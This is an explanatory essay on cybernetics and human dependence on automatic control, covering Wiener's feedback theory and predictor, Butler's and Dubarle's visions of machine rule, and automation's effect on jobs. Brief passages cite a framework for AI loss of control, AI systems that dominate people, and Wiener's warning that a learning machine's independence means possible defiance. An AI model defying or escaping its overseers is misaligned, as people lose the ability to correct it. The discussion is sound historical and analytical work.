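# Human dependence on automated control systems in cybernetic thought since Wiener

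## What did cybernetics mean by control?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a few colleagues chose the name in 1947, after several years of work on wartime gunnery and the nervous system. The field soon attracted engineers, physiologists, mathematicians and anthropologists, who suspected that a gun turret, a human arm and perhaps a whole society stay on course in much the same way. Wiener spent much of his last two decades arguing that automatic machines might come to direct human life.

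The cyberneticians used "control" to mean steering a system towards a goal by acting on information about its present state, a more technical sense than the everyday one of having power over somebody. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, derived the field's name from the Greek for "steersman". A steersman controls a ship in this sense by checking its heading, comparing it with the intended one, moving the rudder, and checking again.

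### The feedback loop

A thermostat does the same job with fewer parts. Someone sets a goal of 20 degrees on the dial, and a thermometer measures 17. The three-degree difference is the error, which the thermostat corrects by switching on the boiler. The thermometer keeps measuring as the room warms, and the boiler stops when the room reaches 20 degrees. Feedback is information about the result of one action that is used to correct the next. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, because it burns for an hour every morning whatever the temperature.

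The thermometer makes this a control system, even though it uses almost no energy and the boiler uses a great deal. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the field, makes the strong claim that information is what goes round the circuit in both organisms and machines, and that energy does not matter to the analysis.

Feedback is very useful in practice because the controller can correct an error without identifying its cause. An open window, a cold night and a weak boiler all produce a low temperature reading, and a thermostat responds to all three in the same way. Wiener's example was a ship's steering engine. If friction holds the tiller back, the difference between the wheel's position and the tiller's grows, which opens the steam valves further and makes the engine push harder.

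For steady signals the algebra is short. Suppose a motor multiplies its input by A, and the loop subtracts 1/C of the output from that input. The whole arrangement then multiplies its input by

B = A / (1 + A/C)

and a small percentage change in A changes B by that percentage divided by (1 + A/C). If A/C is 9, a motor that loses 1% of its strength costs the system only 0.1% of its performance. (This holds only while the loop is stable; a correction that arrives late can make the system overshoot and swing.)

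Wiener found loops of this kind all over the body. Temperature, blood pressure and the acidity of the blood each stay within narrow limits, and he compared the mechanisms that keep them there to the thermostats and governors of a large chemical plant. A thermostat maintains 20 degrees because a person set the dial, but in the grander examples it is easy to forget that the loop does not choose its own target.

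### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener reached these ideas through a problem in gunnery. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and soon began working with the engineer Julian Bigelow on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison (Najafi and Galison, 2003). A gunner therefore had to aim at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

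The simplest way to predict an aircraft's position is to extend its present course in a straight line. Wiener thought this method had much to recommend it, since a pilot who zigzags takes longer to complete his mission. But once the first shell bursts, the pilot will probably dodge. If he could dodge as freely as a good poker player bluffs, prediction would be nearly hopeless. Wiener bet that he could not. Too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious or break up the aircraft. The control surfaces take time to act, and they first change the aircraft's acceleration, which changes its position only later. A frightened pilot also tends to fall back on his training. These constraints leave a regularity in the flight path that a machine might find.

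At a colleague's suggestion, Wiener first tried out his ideas for prediction on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical calculating machine at MIT. The early predictors he and Bigelow later designed could follow a very smooth curve as accurately as desired. But the better they worked on smooth curves, the more violently they oscillated after a small bump in the data. No single design was best for every path, so Wiener and Bigelow treated prediction as a statistical problem. They looked for the weighting of past positions that would minimize the average squared error of the forecast, given how that kind of path usually behaves. They could find this weighting with the calculus of variations, a standard branch of mathematics, and could build a device that applied it.

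In Galison's account, the device started with no data on each new aircraft and predicted its flight from statistics gathered over the previous several tens of seconds. Data from one pilot turned out to be a poor guide to another. Officials who saw the device predict two seconds ahead found the predictions uncanny, but it failed as a weapon because Wiener needed useful predictions ten or twenty seconds ahead and never got them more than a couple of seconds ahead. Wiener put this more tactfully in his own book, writing that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved paths, though the mathematics found other uses in smoothing noisy data.

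The way Wiener and Bigelow had to describe the people involved mattered for cybernetics. They could not question the enemy pilot, so they treated pilot and aircraft as one unit with an input and an output. If the aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference whether the cause was a design flaw, a clumsy pilot or a gust of wind. They had to treat their own gunner the same way, because there was a lag between his decision and his hand moving the controls, and another before the gun turned. A predictor that ignored these lags would aim late. The gun followed the pilot's course and its shells made the pilot change course, so the two enemies formed one loop. Galison argues that this habit of description later influenced how cybernetics saw people in general.

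Wiener wrote that such a machine was designed to "usurp a specifically human function", in this case forecasting the future.

### Purpose as corrected behaviour

If a gunner's arm works by feedback, it ought to fail the way feedback systems fail. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether there was a condition in which a patient who reaches for a pencil overshoots and then swings back and forth without being able to stop. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. The condition, called purpose tremor, often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Wiener and Bigelow had predicted the symptom before they knew it existed, which is some evidence for their theory of voluntary action, though one matching symptom does not prove it.

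The three men then wrote a short paper. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to the predictor project, although guns scarcely figure in it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set out to rescue the idea of purpose from its bad name in science. Teleology, explanation by purposes, had been an embarrassment because it seemed to need a cause that comes after its effect: the acorn grows because of the future oak. (*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) credits the word to the philosopher Christian Wolff, who coined it in 1728.)

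"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" considers only behaviour, defined as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and divides it into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, so that signals from the goal alter the action while it is under way. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for feedback, but a homing torpedo uses it, and so does a person lifting a glass of water. The person chooses the purpose without ordering particular muscles to contract in sequence, and the remaining distance between glass and mouth guides the movement. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour that uses feedback in this way, governed by the margin of error between the present state and the goal. Because that error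 exists in the present, the explanation does not require a future event to cause present behaviour.

The class divides further into behaviour that follows a target and behaviour that predicts where the target will go. A cat chasing a mouse predicts, because it runs towards the place where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the path of the stone as well as that of the target. The anti-aircraft problem requires the same kind of prediction.

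Because none of these definitions depends on what the behaving thing is made of, one vocabulary could now cover people and machines. Goal, error, feedback and prediction mean the same for a torpedo as for a cat, and an engineer's analysis of one might carry over to the other. Rosenblueth and his co-authors claimed that the same method of study fits both organisms and machines, and that nobody had yet found a difference in kind that would rule it out. They did not claim that the two are alike inside, and they listed the differences at some length, including that organisms are built from proteins and machines from metals, and that nerves are slower than radio circuits.

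Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definition of purpose was so wide that it was empty. Najafi and Galison recount his 1950 objection that a clock breaking down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful, as would a brick falling on a passer-by. The objection seems right about the broad term "purposeful", which the 1943 paper itself concedes is vague. It is weaker against the narrower class, because no signal from the passer-by corrects the brick's fall and nothing adjusts the clock towards midnight. Wiener and a colleague drew a similar distinction in replying to another of Taylor's examples, a roulette wheel with a lead weight on its rim. They accepted that the wheel was purposeful but called it passive, unlike a guided missile, which is active. They also held that, as objects of scientific enquiry, humans do not differ from machines.

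Taylor's examples do not address another gap in the paper, which explains how a creature or device pursues a goal but very little about how it acquires one. The drinker wanted water, whereas an engineer gave the torpedo its target, but the two look the same when described as feedback loops.

### From the Macy conferences to the book

The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the article "the first great paper on cybernetics", in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. She met its ideas early, as a member of the group that gathered for the Macy conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch arranged the conferences with the Josiah Macy Foundation. About twenty people from engineering, physiology, psychology and the social sciences attended each one, spending two days on informal papers, arguments and shared meals.

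Mead and her fellow anthropologist Gregory Bateson urged Wiener to work on social problems, which they thought most pressing. He agreed that societies contain feedback, but doubted that the mathematics would help much, because good statistics need long runs of data gathered under constant conditions, and social conditions change too soon. For example, steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, a cheap new way of making steel, are hardly comparable.

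Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* (1948) at the request of a Paris publisher, and the book presented the whole programme to the public. The second edition, published in 1961, added a chapter on learning machines, which change their own rule of action based on past results. By then Wiener regarded the predictor as an early learning machine.

### Three ways to depend on a machine

A theory of feedback loops can describe how a machine keeps to its goal without settling who controls whom. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) draw on cybernetics to address that question in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires what the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means having enough different responses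 to match whatever gets in the way. They also insist that control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a specific level, so a person can lose control of the details while keeping control of the larger aim.

People are dependent on a system when they can no longer reach their goals, or correct the system's course, without it. In arguments about machines, people also use the word "dependence" more loosely, to cover three situations worth distinguishing. A van driver with a navigation device could be in any of them.

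A machine may direct a traveller. When the screen shows a left turn, she takes it, although she can see that market stalls block the street. No person chose that turn. She still controls her destination but has given up control of the route.

Other people may direct the driver through the machine. Her employer loads the day's stops into the device, allots a time to each and receives a record of every delay. The instructions still come from the dashboard, but a manager wrote them. The manager can correct her, but she cannot use the device to reply that the schedule is impossible. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) protested against organisations of this general kind, where all the orders come from above and none return.

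Or she may lose the ability to act without the machine. When the device breaks after five years, no person or machine is giving her orders, but she cannot find her way back to the depot through streets she has driven every working day.

Chin and colleagues report a related division from work by Bales in 2024. It separates AI systems that dominate people, systems that undermine people's power to get what they want, and systems that play the key role in determining humanity's future. The AI holds the power in all three cases, so this division leaves out the manager.

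When the driver switches the device off, the result depends on the situation. If she was only following the screen, she can choose her own route again. If her manager was using the device to run her day, he can still do so by telephone. If she no longer knows the streets, switching it off leaves her stranded.

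## Why did Wiener begin to warn about automatic machines?

The fear that people might become unable to live without their machines is much older than cybernetics. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name Cellarius. In the letter, printed as *Darwin Among the Machines*, he applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, partly as a joke.

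### Butler's machines

Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. People breed them by keeping the useful designs, much as natural selection does with animals, which is how the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century led to the watch. Engineers were also making machines better able to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this ability would do for machines what intellect had done for people. He concluded that people were building their own successors and would become the machines' domestic animals. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

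Butler argued that people could become servants to machines even if the machines were not hostile. People improve machines out of self-interest, and every day more of them spend their lives tending machines. He advised destroying every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he replied, that proved the servitude had already begun.

That reply describes dependence accurately, but needing a thing is different from taking orders from it or from its owner. The same argument would imply that clothing rules the world, since people could not give that up either.

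Butler developed the ideas of *Darwin Among the Machines* in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. An Erewhonian professor has persuaded his countrymen that many of them already live in bondage to machines, from the cradle to the grave. He also warns that if every tool, garment and scrap of machine-made food vanished, the human race would die out in six weeks. He therefore proposes to destroy only the machines that people can spare. The Erewhonians give up every invention of the previous 271 years, a limit they settle after a long quarrel over whether to save a washerwoman's mangle. (Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, cited the novel in 1951.)

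Later writers took the idea in two directions. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people who live alone in underground cells, get everything they need from one global Machine, and have forgotten that human beings built it. The danger they face is that the Machine will break down. In *R.U.R.* (1920), the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that gave English the word "robot", the artificial workers set out to destroy the human race, as Vice recounts.

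Wiener took Butler's warning much more seriously than his biology. He agreed that the danger lies in what people make of machines, and noted that the machines in *Erewhon*, which cannot act for themselves, conquer mankind by using people as their organs. But he read Butler's claims as sharp figures of speech, because nobody in Butler's day understood how automata behave. Steam engines had governors in 1863, but James Clerk Maxwell did not publish a thorough mathematical analysis of them until 1868, which gives Wiener's view some support. Eighty years later engineers had both the mathematics and the electronics. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from *Cybernetics*, held that they had turned Butler's metaphor into an immediate and literal problem.

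### The 1947 letter

Wiener had foreseen the automatic factory before the first atomic bomb was dropped. Around 1940, while considering how to solve equations with many variables, he decided that he needed an electronic machine that could read, write and erase data very fast and work through its own programme of logical steps. Time-and-motion experts had already taught factory managers to think of work as a programme of steps. Wiener connected these ideas and told Vannevar Bush that the automatic factory was coming.

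The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 changed what Wiener was willing to share. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter refusing to send one of his wartime papers to a research scientist who was working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. Scholars customarily share their findings with anyone who seriously asks, but the bombings had convinced Wiener that giving out information is not always innocent. He believed the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He also thought that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, without protecting anyone at home. He promised to publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

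As Wiener told his correspondent, the company could ask the government for the paper, so his refusal did not keep it secret. He was protesting as a formality and to raise the question in public.

In *Cybernetics*, which he was writing in the same year, Wiener concluded that he and his colleagues could not suppress the field. If they held back, they would leave the work to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. But they could explain the science to the public and keep their own research to subjects such as physiology, as far as possible from war and exploitation. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh whatever cybernetics added to the concentration of power. Wiener, who believed that power always gathers in the hands of the most unscrupulous, called this "a very slight hope".

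The letter is hard to reconcile with the book. Wiener's decision to withhold a paper suggests that he thought withholding it mattered, but in the book he says that it hardly does. He had probably given up on stopping the technology but still cared whether he took part in it. If so, he had a practical problem, because somebody was going to develop automatic control and he did not trust the people likely to do it.

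Wiener's own conduct was fairly consistent afterwards. In the introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian, writes that Wiener openly refused any more military-related work and avoided money from government agencies and corporations that might compromise his independence. Most of Wiener's colleagues thought him eccentric. He did remain a professor at MIT, which was deeply involved in the government's peacetime funding of science.

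### The machine as slave labour

Wiener's economic argument starts from the observation that a computer's input and output need not be numbers. In the future automobile plant he described, photoelectric cells and thermometers supply the input, a computer follows its programme (which he called a "taping"), and motors, valves and clutches carry out the orders. Other instruments send the results back to the computer, closing the feedback loop. The same machine could check samples for quality and do most of the accounts.

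Wiener did not think cost would prevent the automatic control of factories. The largest computers of the day cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that paid for designing one-off models, and the parts inside were highly repetitive. A smaller machine, good enough to control a factory, would probably cost a few thousand dollars once manufacturers produced it in moderate numbers.

The automatic machine threatened clerks as much as labourers, since it could take over any work consisting of low-level judgement. Wiener exempted the corner grocery and the corner garage, where the business is too small or the work too varied. He thought farm labourers had some protection too, because they have to cover a lot of ground and deal with different crops and weather.

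The rest of Wiener's argument is about wages. He considered an automatic machine the precise economic equivalent of a slave because it works without pay, though it does not involve the cruelty of human slavery. (He later worried that a slave clever enough to be useful might not stay obedient.) He argued that free workers who compete with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves, because otherwise employers will use the slaves. People who dug with picks already could not compete with the steam shovel at any wage they could live on. Wiener said that the first industrial revolution, which began with steam, had devalued the human arm. In the second, he expected computers to devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but people of average ability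 or less would have nothing left to sell that anyone would pay for.

Wiener saw trouble for people because machines need so few of them, which is almost the reverse of Butler's picture of people enslaved because machines need so many.

Wiener called "competition" the key word in the argument. He did not know whether losing its menial work would be good for humanity, though he thought it might be. He was sure that the money saved was the wrong measure. He proposed a society based on values other than buying and selling, and expected reaching it to take planning and struggle.

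The argument is strongest when a machine can do someone's whole job. If it does only half, the worker may become more valuable, because the other half now limits production. Cheaper goods can also bring in more customers, and so more work. Wiener gave these possibilities little attention, and they turned out to matter a good deal.

### A letter to the unions and a lost essay

Trade unions were the obvious audience for Wiener's warning. By 1947 he had spoken to one or two senior figures in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of American unions. They listened with sympathy, but neither he nor they could take the matter further. He thought union officials knew a great deal about wages and shop-floor disputes but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of work.

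He tried again on 13 August 1949, this time writing to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should go into making automatic controls. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) explained that he had turned the company down. He told Reuther he would have advised it to build a small, cheap, fast computer and connect it to instruments and motors, which he said would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees". He thought the resulting unemployment could only be disastrous with industry organised as it was.

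Wiener proposed that the union get ahead of the corporations by helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for an organisation devoted to labour. If Reuther preferred to suppress the ideas completely, Wiener would support that too and ask for nothing in return, though he warned that others would soon have the same ideas. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for an industrial group with an honest labour policy. He admitted he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

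In his 1947 letter, Wiener refused to give a missile engineer a paper that the man could get elsewhere, but two years later he offered Reuther's trade union the whole design of the automatic factory. In both cases he cared most about who would own the result. SNAC's *Norbert Wiener papers*, an archive record, lists a folder of his correspondence with Reuther from 1949 to 1952, so the exchange went beyond one letter. But the union never went into making control machines.

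In the same year *The New York Times* invited Wiener to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. His essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), stayed unpublished for more than sixty years. According to an article by the journalist John Markoff, reposted by BeyondTHC, the Sunday editor disliked the first draft, so Wiener wrote a second. The paper then asked for the first draft again, hoping to combine the two. Wiener was in Mexico, the draft was in his office at MIT, and he gave up. An independent scholar found the essay in the MIT archives in December 2012.

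The essay explains why clerical work was so exposed to automation. A clerk who multiplies two numbers on paper follows rigid, memorised rules. With an abacus he follows the same rules by moving balls along a wire, and a desk calculator stores the rules in its gears. An electronic computer differs from the calculator only in speed and complexity. Wiener argued that no true thought is lost at any step, because the clerk's procedure never contained any. He concluded that machines can do anything people can do in a clear and intelligible way.

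Wiener foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factory owners adopted automatic machines while valuing workers as they then did. Near the end he also warned that if engineers build machines that learn from experience, every degree of independence they give the machine is a degree of possible defiance. This second danger would remain even in a society that had solved the economic problem.

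### What happened to the jobs

Wiener told Reuther in a letter that a critical situation was bound to arise in "some ten to twenty years". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he gave the same period for the new tools to become established. He expected a major war to shorten it, because the army would take workers and industry would have to replace them with machines. If that happened, he estimated two years in the letter and less than five in the book.

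Others were making similar forecasts. TIME's *Come the Revolution* describes a dinner for managers in Manhattan at which Wiener was guest of honour. Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, told the diners that the new machines could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and 16.5% of white-collar staff. He expected them to replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years. An executive of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, said at the dinner that the machine could work out a complicated payroll for 10,000 people in 40 minutes. The executive was not worried, because he thought people accept new tools gradually, as the tools prove their worth.

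The computer salesman was closer to the truth about timing. As Ronald Bailey wrote in *Were the Luddites right?*, the mass unemployment that Wiener predicted did not occur. Wiener had said it would make the depression of the 1930s look like a pleasant joke. American unemployment reached roughly 25% at the worst of that depression, but it never reached 8% in the twenty years after the letter to Reuther. American factory employment kept growing until 1979. It has fallen by about a third since then, and economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to automation and how much to imports.

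Wiener was right about some industries. He noted that automatic machinery was already widely used in canneries, steel-rolling mills and wire factories, where material flows through continuously, and computer control later spread through oil refineries and chemical works. He was much too optimistic about the assembly line, his main example. He conceded in one sentence that somebody would have to invent devices closer to the human hand guided by the eye, and he thought any competent engineer could think of a dozen ways to position a tool. General Motors installed its first industrial robot in 1961, but final assembly has remained one of the harder parts of car-making to automate.

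In offices, the machines did roughly what Wiener said they would, but their effect on jobs was different from what he predicted. Computers took over payrolls and ledgers, yet the share of Americans in clerical work kept rising until about 1980. As calculation became cheaper, companies seem to have wanted much more of it, along with people to prepare the data and use the results.

Two points count in Wiener's favour. The war with a major power that he feared never came, so his most alarming estimates were never tested. And the slave-labour argument concerns workers' bargaining power as well as the number of jobs. Heims cites David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of the machine-tool industry, which found that automation took skill away from machinists and described the political process behind the change. A machinist who keeps his job may therefore still become easier to replace.

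### The two editions

Wiener made his case to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which he presented as a warning against the purely selfish exploitation of machines. The revised edition of 1954 is noticeably milder. He organised it around Willard Gibbs's influence on modern thought. Gibbs was an American physicist who had helped to bring probability into physics. Heims found the later version tidier but missed the bluntness of the first.

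The biggest cuts in the 1954 edition came at the end of the book and removed most of the criticism of America that had closed the 1950 edition. There, Wiener had accused American conservatives of copying the methods of the Catholic Church and the Communist Party without the belief that gave those methods their force. He had compared the FBI with the Soviet secret police, and called teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional committees a new inquisition. He had also said that Communism's insistence on the dignity and rights of the worker deserved respect.

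Heims suspects that the political climate contributed to the changes in the revised book. In 1954 the government was holding hearings on whether Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, was a security risk, and a publisher might well have preferred a less political book. Wiener was also busy with a lecture tour of India, his autobiography and several pieces of research, and had little interest in the revision. Heims adds that Wiener must have agreed to the changes and that there is no direct evidence of pressure.

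Wiener kept the economic argument almost unchanged in the 1954 edition. He still equated automatic machines with slave labour, and still accused industrialists of taking the profit out of an industry and letting the public pick up the pieces. The main change was a more hopeful outlook. In 1950 he had warned of a "decade or more of ruin and despair", according to a Brooklyn newspaper article reprinted by Afflictor. The 1954 chapter omits that phrase and ends with "hopeful signs". Wiener had attended two large meetings with business managers and was delighted to find many of them aware of the social dangers and of their own obligations. He wrote that he no longer felt as thoroughly pessimistic as before, though he reported nothing that any of these managers had done.

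## Could a machine govern a country?

Wiener's warnings about wages concerned factories and offices. Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic, asked whether the new machines could also do the work of a government. He reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, less than ten weeks after the book came out, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"). Wiener thought highly enough of the review to quote about two pages of it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and write a reply.

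The name "cybernetics" suited the idea of machine government better than Wiener realised when he chose it. In *‘French’ Cybernetics*, Johnson (2014) points out that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the word *cybernétique* in the nineteenth century for a branch of the science of government.

### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle started from machines that already existed or seemed close, listing devices that would read print aloud to the blind, search the world's libraries, predict an aircraft's position, run a postal bank and play chess. All of them gather information and work methodically towards a piece of knowledge or a decision. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, finds this strikingly far-sighted, because France had no computers in 1948 and the rest of the world had hardly any. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French critics of technology Pièces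 et main d'œuvre, reprints Dubarle's whole article.

A governing machine would gather data on a population and compute political decisions. It might collect figures on production and markets, for example, and work out how the situation would probably develop, given average human psychology and the measures open to the government at that moment. (Wiener's English version has "quantities which it is possible to measure" here. The French can bear either meaning, but a machine meant to govern would need to consider policies.)

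Dubarle knew that human affairs allow only statements about what is probable, but he did not think this ruled out a governing machine. The anti-aircraft predictor already worked with probable positions, and the chess machine could also choose the best move, at least within limits.

To connect prediction with decision, Dubarle borrowed the theory of games, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had set out in 1944. In their sense, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on what all the players choose, and each plans on the assumption that the others will also play as well as they can. The theory shows that if both sides play chess perfectly, every game must end the same way, most probably in a draw, although nobody can work through enough combinations to find out. Dubarle thought that government was also a game, with many more players,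 far more complicated data and incomplete rules.

The governing machine would make the state the best-informed player on every question and the only one able to coordinate all the partial decisions. If a steel company held out for a higher price, for example, the state would already know the company's stocks and debts and could calculate how long its customers would wait. The company would have to cooperate with the plan or go bankrupt. Dubarle expected such a state to put every other player in this position without violence, simply by playing the game well, so that people would still be free to choose but would have only one choice worth making.

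### Rules that change during play

After describing the machine, Dubarle gave a good reason to doubt that it would work. Unlike the rules of chess, which stay the same during play, the rules of politics depend on the results so far and on how people feel about them, and they can change very quickly. For example, if a government's machine forecasts a sugar shortage for March and the news gets out, shoppers will buy up the sugar in February.

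Dubarle's own example was the Gallup poll, which had wrongly forecast Harry Truman's defeat in the American presidential election eight weeks earlier. The example does not suit his argument especially well, because Gallup had stopped interviewing some time before the vote, so the forecast rested partly on old data, and the poll probably did not make voters change sides.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions. The American social scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster could in principle publish a forecast that stays true after voters have read it. Suppose a candidate would win 52% if nobody published a forecast, and loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 52% would be wrong, because she would get 51%. But a forecast of 51⅓% would lower her share by two-thirds of a point, to exactly 51⅓%. The pollster has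 to know the size of the reaction in advance, however, and Dubarle's difficulty was that the reaction keeps changing. Wiener had made a similar complaint when he told Mead and Bateson that social conditions change too quickly to yield good statistics.

Dubarle could see only two conditions under which the predictions would be stable. Either the mass of players is so unaware of what is happening that a skilled player can exploit them, perhaps with some means of paralysing their awareness, or people willingly hand their decisions to one or a few privileged players for the sake of a stable game. (Wiener's translation has "ignorance" for the French *inconscience*, which is closer to unawareness. People could know a great deal and still not notice that somebody was steering them.)

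The word "only" seems too strong. Electricity companies can predict that demand will rise on a cold evening, and publishing the forecast does not lead people to use less. Much of ordinary administration is like this. Dubarle's argument works best where people gain by surprising the forecaster, as they do in bargaining, speculation and elections. Game theory supports him there, since a good poker player chooses partly at random so that an opponent cannot learn to predict his play.

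Dubarle feared that the century would swing between endless turbulence and an enormous world state that accepted deliberate injustice in order to make the masses happy on average. He called the result "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". As a practical step, he suggested that the teams working on cybernetics add some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

Dubarle soon became calmer. Triclot notes that in the September 1950 issue of the magazine *Esprit*, Dubarle wrote that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it. The magazine's editor, Albert Béguin, continued the attack on technocrats in the same issue, some years before philosophers made this attack a general charge against cybernetics.

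Triclot also offers an explanation for why Dubarle saw a government in a calculating machine. Louis Couffignal, who was trying to build a French computer, had modelled his design on an office of human calculators dividing up the work. About half of Dubarle's list of machines seems to come from an article by Couffignal, and a reader of that article could easily have imagined the computer as a very fast ministry. Couffignal's design had no stored programme or large memory, and his project failed in 1952.

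### Wiener's reply

Wiener worried that a person or a group might use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else. He did not expect such a machine to take power by itself, because he thought it far too crude, without a thousandth of the purposive, independent behaviour of a human being. He also worried about political leaders who governed without the machine but used techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been conceived mechanically.

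Wiener thought that the machine's great weakness, its inability to account for the enormous range of things people might do, had protected them so far. It could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, where individuals no longer differed in any way that mattered. (Entropy is the physicist's measure of disorder, and it rises as the differences within a closed system even out.) Dubarle had said that the machine's forecasts would be stable if people were unaware or compliant, and Wiener added that it could rule if they were all alike. Since these conditions all concern the people, a ruler who could not build a cleverer machine might try to make the population easier to predict.

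The judgement that the machine was too crude applied to the technology of 1950 and could go out of date. But Wiener's fear of the people who would use the machine becomes more serious as it improves.

Wiener thought that both sides of the Cold War already had something like a governing machine, in which a "machine-like group of men", rather than a single machine, made policy using a mechanical technique. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be the first step towards one that evaluated military situations. Wiener warned his readers to take this seriously, since game theory had made a deep impression in Washington. American work mostly assumed that both opponents had unlimited abilities. He suspected that the Russians had improved on it by treating the other side's fatigue as part of the game, though he gave no example.

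His complaint applies best to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a planner has no reason to seek a settlement. Game theory does not assume that every conflict is like this. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling used it to analyse how enemies who both want to avoid a war can bargain.

Wiener argued that if an organisation uses people as cogs and levers rather than as responsible human beings, it hardly matters that they are made of flesh and blood. He counted bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations among these "machines of flesh and blood". A clerk who must reject every form that lacks a stamp is already part of such a machine, and replacing her with a computer would make little difference to the applicant.

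The clerk can telephone the applicant, or take the form upstairs and argue, so Wiener's comparison holds only to the extent that her employer prevents her from doing so. Wiener seems to have accepted this, because he limited the claim to organisations that do not use people "in their full right". If he was right, governing machines existed long before computers, and a country could not get rid of them by banning computers.

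He added that neither kind of machine can give the right answers to people who ask the wrong questions. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior officials, made a similar point in *Le Monde* in 1980, writing that machines for governing might make their owners more effective but not wiser. At the time, the average French person already appeared in 200 files.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

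Wiener suspected that a machine would be too simple for the people it governed. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents an arithmetical counterpart to this idea as a game for two players. D, representing disturbances, moves first. R, the regulator, sees the move and replies. A table gives the outcome of each pair of moves, and R tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

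Suppose a ministry faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has four responses, none of which gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Each response can then produce a particular outcome, such as "the shops have bread", for only one disturbance, so the four together can produce it for at most four. The 12 disturbances therefore lead to at least 12/4 = 3 different outcomes. To ensure that the shops have bread whichever disturbance occurs, the ministry would need 12 responses.

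Ashby measured variety by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

With logarithms to base 2, the example gives 3.58 − 2 = 1.58, which is the logarithm of 3. This is only a lower limit, since a ministry that always gave the same response would get 12 different outcomes. The regulator also has an advantage in this game because it sees every disturbance clearly before responding.

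The condition about repeated outcomes is easy to overlook. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only gin and sherry, because sherry suits both men. Some public measures work the same way, as clean water does against both cholera and typhoid.

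Passive protection helps too. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* mentions the tortoise, whose shell protects it from bites and blows without its having to decide anything. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short online account, accounts for this kind of buffering by subtracting another term from the right-hand side of the inequality. A government's equivalent would be a grain reserve.

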